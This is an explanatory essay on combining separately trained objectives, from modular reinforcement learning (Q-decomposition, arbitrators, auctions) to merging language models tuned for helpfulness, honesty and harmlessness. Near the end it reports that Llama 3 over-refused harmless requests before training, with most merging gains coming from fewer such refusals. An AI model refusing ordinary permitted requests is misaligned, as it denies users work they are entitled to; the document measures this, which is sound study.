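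Laroche and colleagues tested these ideas in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with two randomly moving ghosts and up to 75 fruits in a maze. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but the sub-agent for each possible fruit needs only Pac-Boy's position and whether its fruit is still there. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. When the sub-agents learned separately by Q-learning with a discount of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With a discount of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but when random noise was added to the rewards, these short-sighted sub-agents could no longer detect distant fruits. Sub-agents that estimated the value of the arbitrator's policy, at a discount of 0.9, did better even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

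### Four assumptions about the next action

Sarsa and Q-learning are not the only options. A sub-agent can also learn values as if all later actions will be random. Juozapaitis and colleagues use another method, in which the system first finds the action with the largest sum in the next state, and every sub-agent then updates towards its own value for that action. Their name for it is decomposed reward Q-learning. In the waiting example, the four assumptions give these results:

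| Learning rule | Next action it assumes | Total value of waiting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning | The sub-agent's own favourite | 1.8 | Waits forever |
| Random | Any action, with equal chance | 0.86 | Moves |
| Sarsa | The action the system takes | At most 0.9 | Moves |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning | The action with the largest sum | 0.9 | Moves |

The assumption that future actions are random is wrong, but all the sub-agents share it, so they evaluate the same policy and their values add up properly. This prevents attractors and keeps the agent moving, but it does not make the policy good. Laroche and colleagues note that an agent using this rule would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walk across it might end in a fall. In Pac-Boy, the agent avoided the ghosts so strongly that it rarely ate all the fruit. Even so, according to Laroche and colleagues,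 van Seijen and colleagues beat the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with the random rule, after splitting the game into hundreds of subtasks.

Sarsa has a milder version of this problem. Learning agents sometimes act at random to explore, and Sarsa's values include the effects of those random moves. An agent that learns beside a cliff occasionally steps off it, so its safety sub-agent will overestimate how dangerous that path is once the agent stops exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Sarsa therefore gets only close to the optimal policy while exploration continues. They prove that decomposed reward Q-learning reaches the optimal policy, with correct values for every sub-agent, provided the system stores a separate number for each state and action and keeps trying them all.

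The proof does not cover neural networks, which estimate values for states they have not seen. In the experiments, though, network versions of both Sarsa and decomposed reward Q-learning found the best route in the grid world. They also learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely and consistently, while the policy from separate Q-learning kept getting worse.

If each sub-agent's values are correct, a developer can also use them to see why the system chose one action over another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's values from another's for each objective. In the rabbit's table above, east scores 2 less than north for food but 7 more for avoiding the wolf, so the rabbit gave up some food for safety. With separate Q-learning, this explanation can mislead, because each sub-agent's values assume that it alone will choose the system's later actions. *Value Function Decomposition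 for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the same kind of decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues used it to find out why agents fail to learn.

### What the guarantee requires

Unlike most combinations of separately trained components, Q-decomposition comes with a proof that the parts will work well together. The proof has demanding conditions, however. The designer must want to maximize the sum of the rewards and must put the rewards on comparable scales.

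Each sub-agent may also need more information than its own reward depends on. Laroche and colleagues proved that the system is optimal when every sub-agent estimates the value of the arbitrator's policy and observes the full state. A food sub-agent that doesn't know where the wolf is can't predict when the rabbit will run away, so its Q-values may be wrong. Reducing the number of states from 15,625 to 625 can therefore remove the guarantee of optimality. In practice, performance may suffer only slightly. The Pac-Boy sub-agents had to guess the arbitrator's next action from partial information, and they still learned a nearly optimal policy.

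The sub-agents have separate rewards, but each has to learn from the behaviour of the whole system. This is the most awkward condition for anyone who wants replaceable parts. *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003), which introduced an equivalent method in the same year as Russell and Zimdars, gives as its motive that policies optimised separately "may or may not perform well when they are merged". If a developer replaces the wolf sub-agent with a more cautious one, the rabbit will take different routes, and the food sub-agent's values will be out of date until it has learned from the new behaviour. A bank that installed a stricter honesty component would face the same problem if its other components had learned to predict the old one.

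### Keeping four bodily needs in balance

At their best, a modular agent and a single agent trained on the summed reward behave the same way, so any performance advantage must come from how they learn. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) looked for such an advantage in a task modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set level.

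Their agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It has four internal levels, one per resource, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent moves to a cell that contains the matching resource. Staying in one corner therefore raises one level while the other three fall. The agent sees the nine cells around it and its own four levels, and it learns over a single life of 30,000 steps.

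Dulberg and colleagues compared a single Q-learning network with a modular agent made of four smaller ones, one per level. Both had about 1.09 million parameters in total. The modular agent added up its four networks' Q-values for each action and took the action with the largest sum. Each of its networks received the same inputs as the single network, so the modular agent did not benefit from a smaller state.

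The rewards depended on the gap $d_i$ between each level and its target. Writing $d_i'$ for the gap after a step, they were:

$$\text{each sub-agent:}\quad r_i = d_i^2 - d_i'^2$$

$$\text{single network:}\quad r = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^4} - \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i'^4}$$

When one gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9, its sub-agent receives a reward of 0.19. If the other three gaps are also 1 and stay there, the single network receives 0.088 for the same step. The single network's reward is not the sum of the four separate rewards, and it depends more heavily on the largest gap. The experiment therefore changed both the overall objective and the number of networks, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the results.

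Dulberg and colleagues first tested how much exploration each agent needed. Both agents began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves then fell to 1% over a period that ranged from a single step to 10,000. The single network improved as this period grew longer, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks even when the period was a single step. They hypothesize that the sub-agents explore for one another. This seems plausible, since when the need for water drives the agent's movements, the sub-agent for food also learns about the places along the way.

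In the second test, they changed the agent's body halfway through its life by fixing the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before, and measured how well the agents controlled the other three. Across 50 runs of each agent, the modular agent reached a stable balance sooner before the change and kept it afterward. The single network lost control of the remaining levels and did not clearly recover.

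The reward formulas may account for much of that difference. A level fixed at 20 has a permanent gap of 15, which dominates the sum under the single network's square root. Before the level was fixed, closing another gap from 1 to 0.9 earned the single network 0.088. Afterward it earns about 0.0008, over 100 times less, while the sub-agent responsible for that gap still earns 0.19. A single network trained on the plain sum of the four separate rewards would also have kept its incentive, but Dulberg and colleagues did not test one. The experiment does show that one objective can outweigh the others when a formula blends them before training, and that separate rewards prevent this.

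The experiments also provide little evidence about attractors. The modular agent used separate Q-learning, the method that fails in the waiting example, but with a discount factor of only 0.5. Dulberg and colleagues chose that value because it worked best for the single network. At 0.5, waiting and moving have equal value in the two-goal example, and a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full value. Tasks that need longer planning would be a harder test of the modular design.

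A follow-up by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a wider variety of simulated environments. Modular agents again explored without being forced to and coped better when the environment changed. They also balanced their needs better than single agents as the number of needs grew. The group attributes this to the built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations.

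Small worlds like these are good for isolating a mechanism, because researchers can repeat a run 50 times and change one thing at a time. They are a poor guide to how large the benefit would be in a language model. The task also suits separate objectives unusually well, because an agent that is both hungry and thirsty can eat first and drink later, while an assistant has to be helpful and harmless in the same reply.

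## Choosing a rule for components that disagree

Q-decomposition adds up the sub-agents' Q-values, which makes sense only if a value of 1 means the same thing for every sub-agent. For example, an agent that can go north, go east or stay might have one sub-agent for food and one for danger.

| Action | Food | Danger | Sum | Danger × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
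| East | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 |

North has the highest sum. If the danger sub-agent's designer had happened to use rewards ten times larger, staying would have the highest sum. With a multiplier between about 1.3 and 3, east would.

Testing the danger sub-agent alone would not reveal the problem. Multiplying all its rewards by ten does not change how it ranks the actions, so it behaves the same way whenever it has sole control. Simpkins and Isbell point out that earlier research on modular agents avoided the problem because a single team wrote all the rewards together. The problem appears once developers combine sub-agents that different people wrote.

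### Five conditions that no arbitrator can meet

A better formula might seem to be the answer. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that there is a limit to what any formula can do. When an agent has three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all of these conditions:

- Universality: the arbitrator can handle any possible set of sub-agents, whatever their preferences.
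- Unanimity: if every sub-agent prefers north to east, so does the arbitrator.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbitrator's choice between north and east depends only on how the sub-agents value those two actions. A sub-agent therefore can't influence that choice by misreporting its view of staying.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one sub-agent's Q-values by ten, or by any other positive number, changes nothing.
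- Non-dictatorship: no single sub-agent always gets its way.

The result comes from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Here the sub-agents are the members, and the arbitrator is the voting rule.

Independence and scale invariance together prevent the arbitrator from using the size of the sub-agents' values. To compare north with east, it may use only the values for those two actions, which for the danger sub-agent are 0 and 0.3. Multiplying all of a sub-agent's values by a positive constant must not change the outcome, and the proof treats the zero point as arbitrary too, so adding a constant must not change it either. Together, these changes can turn 0 and 0.3 into any other pair in which east is higher, such as 50 and 900, so the arbitrator can use only the fact that the danger sub-agent prefers east. It has to work from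 rankings alone, and the economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved that every such rule fails. With three or more options, a rule that always produces a consistent ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence must have a dictator.

For two sub-agents the proof is short. Suppose food ranks north above east, danger ranks east above north, and the arbitrator sides with food. By universality, the sub-agents can have any view of staying, so consider these rankings:

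- Food: north, east, stay.
- Danger: east, stay, north.

The arbitrator ranks north above east, as before. It ranks east above staying, because both sub-agents do. To be consistent, it must then rank north above staying, although danger ranks them the other way. Food has now won a second disagreement, and by independence it wins that one wherever the sub-agents rank east. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that food wins every disagreement, which makes it a dictator. If the arbitrator had sided with danger, danger would be the dictator. Calling north and east a tie doesn't help, because the same rankings would still put north above staying, and food would then win every pair, including the supposedly tied one.

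With more sub-agents, a similar argument shows that the group that can win every disagreement can be narrowed repeatedly until only one sub-agent remains. The argument requires a third action, so it doesn't apply when there are only two, and majority voting then meets all five conditions.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but an arbitrator can still choose well for a particular set of sub-agents. A designer can also use the theorem to see which conditions each method fails. Plain addition, for instance, meets every condition except scale invariance.

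If no value is negative and every sub-agent's zero has an agreed meaning, the arbitrator can multiply the values instead of adding them. This rule is scale-invariant, but its choice still depends on where each sub-agent's zero is set. In the example, the products are 0 for north, 0.18 for east and 0 for staying, so the agent goes east. If the danger sub-agent's author had written the same preferences as penalties of −0.5, −0.2 and 0, the products would be −0.5, −0.12 and 0, and the agent would stay.

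### A common scale, or a restricted set of sub-agents

An arbitrator could fix this by automatically rescaling each sub-agent's values to run from 0 to 1. Danger's values then become 0, 0.6 and 1, the sums are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the agent goes east regardless of the original scales.

This gives up independence. If we add a fourth action, walking west into the wolf's den, which food values at 0 and danger at −2, danger's values now run from −2 to 0.5. Stretching them gives 0.8 for north, 0.92 for east and 1 for staying. The sums are 1.8, 1.52 and 1.0, so the agent goes north. The agent would never go west, but adding that action has changed its choice between the others because it makes the real danger to the north look small.

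In reward models trained on human comparisons, a given difference in score always corresponds to the same rate of preference, which seems to give the scores a natural unit. That unit measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much is at stake. If 88% of raters prefer one reply for its slightly politer tone, and 88% prefer another because it leaves out a dangerous instruction, both replies lead their alternatives by two points. Smith and colleagues think some relative scale has to be set, but they leave open whether an agent could learn it.

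Another option is to give up universality and accept only sub-agents whose preferences are compatible. If they all pursue the same goal, for example, their values are already in the same unit. Bhat and colleagues thought it more realistic to assume that sub-agents have different and possibly conflicting goals.

Majority voting can also settle conflicts when the components' preferences follow a common order. Suppose the possible replies to a question run from a full answer through a partial one to a refusal, and each of three components ranks replies lower the further they are from its top choice. The middle of the three top choices then beats every other reply in a majority vote, without any need to compare the components' scoring scales. An honesty component might easily break this pattern by ranking both a full answer and an open refusal above a misleading partial answer. The developer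 would have to check every new component for such exceptions, which makes components much less convenient to replace.

### Thresholds and smoother trade-offs

A developer can also rank the objectives. Under strict priority for safety, food matters only when danger values two actions equally. A threshold is less extreme, because the agent first secures a minimum level of safety and then maximises performance. If the danger value has to be at least 0.2, north is ruled out and the agent goes east, which food values more than staying. Changing the scale of the food sub-agent can't alter this result, but if the danger sub-agent's author divides its rewards by ten, no action reaches 0.2 and the agent falls back on the safest one, which is to stay.

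Smith and colleagues compared a threshold with a smoother trade-off in the breakable-bottles task, which they took from Vamplew and colleagues. An agent carries bottles from one end of a five-cell corridor to the other until it has delivered two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance on each cell of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. The performance reward is 25 for each delivery, minus 1 for each step. A separate safety reward penalises bottles on the ground. The researchers scored the agent on its performance reward minus 50 for each bottle left broken, but the agent never received this penalty.

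The smoother rule passes each objective's Q-value $x$ through a curve and then adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A value of 3 becomes 1.4, while −3 becomes −19.1. Large losses on one objective therefore outweigh large gains on another, but every objective always has some influence.

The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. They also used several other tasks, including one in which the agent has to push a box out of its way and must take the slower of two routes to avoid leaving the box stuck in a corner.

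| Rule | Bottles, during training | Bottles, after training | Box, during training | Box, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.5 | 27.4 | −15.0 | −4.0 |
| Threshold | 1.8 | 36.0 | 10.8 | 40.0 |
| Smooth curve | 6.5 | 36.0 | −10.3 | 4.4 |

On the bottle task, the smooth rule learned faster but ended up no better than the threshold. Smith and colleagues suggest that the threshold agent gives performance little weight until it has met its safety requirement. While still exploring, it may rate every action that would finish the job as too risky, and so stall. The smooth rule gives the agent some reason to deliver bottles from the start. On the box task, the threshold was far better during and after training.

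Neither rule removes the need for calibration. When the researchers divided the safety reward by 100 in the bottle task, the final score fell from 36 to about 17 with the threshold and to 7 with the smooth curve. So a developer who adds a safety component with unusually small rewards could get a careless agent from either rule. The evidence comes from tiny worlds in which someone could write down the correct penalty for a broken bottle, and I don't expect it to settle which rule is better for a language model.

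### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues proposed making the arbitrator a "benevolent dictator" but did not specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method, called Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner. Its actions are the sub-agents, so it learns whom to put in charge. The system repeats four steps:

1. The arbitrator observes the state and selects a sub-agent.
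2. The agent takes that sub-agent's highest-valued action, apart from occasional random moves during training.
3. The arbitrator receives a reward of its own and updates its estimate of how good it is to put that sub-agent in charge in that state.
4. Every sub-agent updates its Q-values from its own reward.

The arbitrator doesn't use the sub-agents' Q-values directly. Multiplying them by ten doesn't change any sub-agent's highest-valued action, so it doesn't change what the arbitrator learns.

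Simpkins and Isbell tested this on the rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, using these rewards:

| What happens in a step | Food sub-agent | Wolf sub-agent | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The rabbit meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With these rewards, Arbi-Q and Q-decomposition reached similar scores. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf sub-agent's rewards by ten, to imitate a component that another programmer had written. Q-decomposition settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q also did equally well when its sub-agents learned by Q-learning, which causes trouble for an arbitrator that adds up their values. The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because the score was the arbitrator's reward, which Q-decomposition never trained on.

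Someone still has to write the overall reward. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent should avoid the wolf or eat at all (to live longer), or imagining the score in a video game. A designer can easily set a strange trade-off by accident. In their own example, a meal earns half a point more than an uneventful step, and being eaten earns half a point less. Ignoring later consequences, one extra meal makes up for one death.

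Arbi-Q therefore moves the calibration problem to a single place, the overall reward. That helps a developer who often replaces sub-agents, since the overall reward can stay the same. It helps less with an AI assistant, because the developer would have to specify in the overall reward how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness. Developers who use joint training already have to specify this trade-off, and one attraction of separate objectives was not having to.

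Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise, because it uses only each sub-agent's highest-valued action. In the opening example it never goes east, which ranks second for both. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with an arbitrator that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each sub-agent in each state. The arbitrator multiplies each sub-agent's Q-values by its weight, adds the results for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. Weights of 0.3 for food and 0.6 for danger give 0.30 for north, 0.36 for east and 0.30 for staying, so it goes east. If danger's rewards were ten times larger, the arbitrator could learn a weight of 0.06 for danger and still go east.

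Learned weights can also keep an agent from waiting forever between two goals. Giving all the weight to the left-goal sub-agent makes moving left worth 1 and waiting worth 0.9, so the agent moves. Partly for this reason, Gupta and colleagues let their sub-agents use Q-learning, expecting the arbitrator to compensate for the sub-agents' inflated values. They report that the method was highly robust to mismatched scales and clearly beat earlier modular methods. On the Atari game Qbert, it matched a standard single learner and needed less experience. But like Arbi-Q, it requires an overall reward as well as one for each sub-agent.

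### Objectives that discount the future differently

Even a perfect common scale doesn't help when objectives differ in how much they value the future. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the play objective cares mostly about today. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives' values gives these totals:

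| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The proof assumes that each objective, and the combination, ranks uncertain outcomes by their expected value, and that two plans that are equally good under every objective are equally good under the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, plus a constant. Finally, the agent should be dynamically consistent, meaning that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match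 the preferences it will have tomorrow.

Seen from today, tomorrow's values count for $w_1\gamma_1V_1 + w_2\gamma_2V_2$, because each objective applies its own discount. A consistent agent with a single discount factor $\gamma$ would count them as $\gamma(w_1V_1 + w_2V_2)$. If the two are to agree whatever the values are, then

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma$$

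Every objective must have some influence, so neither weight is zero, and the discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ must therefore be equal. If they differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine the objectives consistently. Q-decomposition avoids this problem by requiring all sub-agents to share a discount factor.

The proposed repair lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, so it must remember one extra number per objective. Both weights start at 1. After a day of play, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan and works.

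The drawback of this consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, the weight on work is more than 350 times the weight on play. That may be acceptable for a single person's plan, but it is harder to defend in a system that serves people whose preferences change, or a later generation. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the weights drift back towards their current starting values. In a variant where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, one setting makes it play once, work for 50 days and then play every tenth day. This barely lowers the value for the first day's decision-maker, from 3.200 to 3.198. The speed of the drift is still a value judgement, as is the overall discount factor, which the theorem leaves open.

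### Sub-agents that bid for control

Economists have another way to combine self-interested parties, which is to let them trade. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent in which each possible action belongs to a sub-agent, and the sub-agents bid at every step for the right to act. The highest bidder acts but pays only the second-highest bid. It then collects any reward from the environment and, in effect, sells the new state to the next winner. Its profit is

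$$\text{profit} = r + \gamma\, b_{\text{next}} - b_{\text{second}}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b_{\text{next}}$ is the highest bid at the next step and $b_{\text{second}}$ is the second-highest bid at this one.

In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid what the prize is worth, whatever the others do, because bidding higher risks winning at a loss and bidding lower risks missing a profit. Suppose the agent is two steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the last step, the right to move towards the goal is worth 1, so the sub-agent for that move bids 1. The sub-agent that acts one step earlier can expect to collect 0.9 × 1, so it bids 0.9. These bids are the Q-values of the best policy, so the sub-agent with the best action always bids highest.

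The prize depends on later bids, so the guarantee is weaker than in a single auction. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the optimal Q-values is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no sub-agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. But there are also bad equilibria. If one sub-agent values acting at 1 and another at 2, the first can bid 100 while the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would lose money by outbidding it. Chang and colleagues therefore give every sub-agent a clone that can perform the same action. The clone has the same valuation, so its bid raises the second-highest bid to the true value and makes overbidding expensive.

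In their experiments, clones brought the bids closer to the true values. In a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, the agents without clones failed to find the best policy. The cloned version also adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same pre-trained routines when the researchers moved the reward from one goal to another. The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that learning will reach it. Chang and Kaushik's (2020) popular account of the work, also called *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, describes the setting as restricted.

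The result doesn't cover sub-agents with different objectives, such as finding food and staying safe. The sub-agents compete for profit, but all the money in their economy comes from a single reward from the environment. If sub-agents with separate rewards bid against each other, the one with the larger reward scale would win more often, just as its reward would dominate if the rewards were added together. A developer could prevent this by giving each sub-agent a fixed budget in a shared currency, but the budgets would then act as weights on the objectives, and someone would have to choose them.

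## Combining trained language models by weights or probabilities

A developer who has fine-tuned one language model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can average their weights to make one new model, or run both models and combine their next-token probabilities. Neither method needs a router or further training, because a person sets the balance between the objectives with a preference vector. Modular reinforcement learning instead combines sub-agents through the values they assign to a handful of actions, but developers usually don't have such values for fine-tuned language models.

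### Averaging the weights

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights $\theta_i$ and the weights $\theta_0$ of the model it started from:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding several task vectors to the starting model can produce one model that is good at all the tasks:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

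The number $\lambda$ scales the change. With a single task vector and $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied the idea to models trained on different rewards. They fine-tune one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and take a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

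Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.54 in the helpfulness model and 0.47 in the harmlessness model. Its entries in the two task vectors are 0.04 and −0.03. Adding both entries to the starting weight gives 0.51, while averaging the two models equally gives 0.505. Averaging shrinks any change that only one model made, and shrinks it more as the number of models grows.

Soups are attractive because two training runs are enough to produce every balance between two rewards. Rame and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that summarised news and Reddit posts, answered technical questions, wrote film reviews and acted as assistants. For the summaries, they compared the soups with a series of jointly trained models and found nearly the same trade-offs. They measured the area between each trade-off front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Joint training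 did better on news (0.340 against 0.367), and the soup did better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

These rewards did not conflict sharply. For summaries, one reward model rewarded completeness and the other factual accuracy. For the assistant, all the reward models scored whether a reply was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. The closest case to a safety trade-off was a simulated humanoid learning to walk, where one reward measured only speed and the other also penalised forceful movements. The soups balanced these two rewards well, but a model trained on the average of the two did slightly better.

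### Why an average of two networks can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks is not necessarily good. But it can be, as in a toy network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, that multiplies its input by $uv$. Starting from (1, 1), one round of fine-tuning moves the weights to (1.1, 1) and a separate round moves them to (1, 1.1), so both versions multiply by 1.1. Their average, (1.05, 1.05), multiplies by 1.1025, which is almost the same.

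Now suppose two networks, trained from scratch, end up with weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Both multiply their input by 4, but the average of their weights is (0, 0), which multiplies it by 0.

A network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, so when two networks stay close to a common starting point, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. Rame and colleagues prove a version of this for models whose weights remain close. In their image-captioning experiment, averaging the outputs worked even better than averaging the weights, but required running both networks. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes the same pattern in a network's internal features. Adding two task vectors to a model produces features at each layer that are roughly the sum of those each vector would produce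 alone.

What Rame and colleagues need is that, for every reward $R_k$ and every set of weights,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Rame and colleagues hypothesize that if the helpfulness model scores 80 for helpfulness and the harmlessness model scores 40, a model with the equal average of their weights will score at least 60. They also hypothesize that such averaged models, called soups, lie on the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights and curve along the same directions. For real networks, the support is experimental.

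Even if the inequality holds, it shows only weak compatibility. Wang and colleagues' best merge for safety kept only about a third of the safety specialist's gain, yet it could still satisfy the inequality. If the other four specialists were about as safe as the base model, the five safety scores would average about 43, and the merge scored higher than that.

### When averaging fails

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several causes of failure in merging. Fine-tuning with very different learning rates can leave models in separate low-loss regions, so that their average falls in the high-loss region between them. Results also get worse as the number of models grows and their tasks become less alike. The survey describes the exact conditions for success as an open problem.

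Two models can compute the same function and still merge badly. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from attention layers, which multiply two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, just as (2, 2) and (−2, −2) give the same product in the toy network, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. This is unlikely to happen when both models are fine-tuned from the same starting weights, though the training objective doesn't rule it out.

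*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that some combinations of tasks led to severe performance losses under every merging method it tested. These collapses correlated strongly with incompatibility between the models' internal representations, but hardly at all with measures of conflict between their weights. This suggests that checking how often two task vectors push the same weight in opposite directions is a poor way to predict which merges will fail. The study also derives a theoretical limit on how well tasks can merge, whatever the method. If that result carries over to alignment objectives, a better formula for combining weights won't work for every pair of components.

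### Merging against joint training on all three objectives

Developers can train a model for several objectives jointly by mixing datasets instead of blending rewards. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared data mixing with model merging for achieving helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

They began with two models that could already follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They trained all the weights by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The ten preference datasets fell into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, Yang and colleagues trained one model on each group and combined the five. For joint training, they trained one model on data from every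 group and chose the mixture in three ways:

- A simple rule fixed the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data. One to ten usually worked best.
- ArmoRM, a reward model that scores replies on several dimensions, selected the examples.
- Hummer, a measure of how much preference datasets conflict, guided the filtering.

Yang and colleagues tried twelve existing merging methods that need no further training. Some, including Rewarded Soups, take plain or weighted averages. Others first discard part of each task vector, either by size or at random. TSVM uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's task vector into patterns ranked by strength. It keeps the strongest patterns and adjusts them so that those from different models overlap less. Yang and colleagues also added RESM, their own extension of TSVM. In each layer, RESM weights the models by their unusually large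 changes, and it varies how many patterns it keeps.

Eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge measured helpfulness. The honesty score is the share of 500 replies in which GPT-4, acting as judge, found no made-up information. Two tests measured harmlessness. SaladBench measures how often replies are safe, and OR-Bench checks for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Higher scores are better on every test. The last column averages the percentage improvements over the starting model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

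| Model and method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Avoiding over-refusal | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Rewarded Soups | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
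| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Rewarded Soups | 42.2 | 60.7 | 81.4 | 72.5 | −0.2% |
| TSVM | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach, and RESM had the higher average gain on both Llama 3 and Mistral. But on Llama 3, the best data mixture did better than RESM on helpfulness and safe replies, while RESM did better on honesty and over-refusal. On Mistral, RESM did better on everything except honesty, which fell slightly under both methods. The honesty differences are small enough to be chance, since RESM's lead of 2.6 points on Llama 3 is 13 replies out of 500.

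Harmlessness accounts for 11.6 of the 15 points RESM gained on Llama 3, but all of that comes from refusing fewer harmless requests. The share of safe replies fell from 91.2% to 89.9%. Llama 3 refused far too often before training, so this was worth fixing, but a developer who wanted a safer model would have done better with the data mixture.

Results depend heavily on the merging method, and a developer would have had little basis for choosing one in advance. Of the twelve existing methods, three beat the best data mixture on Llama 3 and three did on Mistral, but only TSVM did on both. (Hummer's published averages for Llama 3 are higher than its individual scores imply. Recalculating them gives a gain of about 8.8%, which six of the twelve methods beat.) The methods that discard changes at random varied from run to run, and sometimes did well on one model and poorly on the other.

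Two of the five merged models had mixed objectives, so the experiment provides less evidence about single-objective components than its title implies. On Llama 3, the model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together gained 9.7% by itself, nearly as much as the best data mixture. The model trained on harmlessness alone gained 0.5%, and the one trained on honesty alone lost 0.3%. The successful merges therefore included a component that joint training had already balanced.

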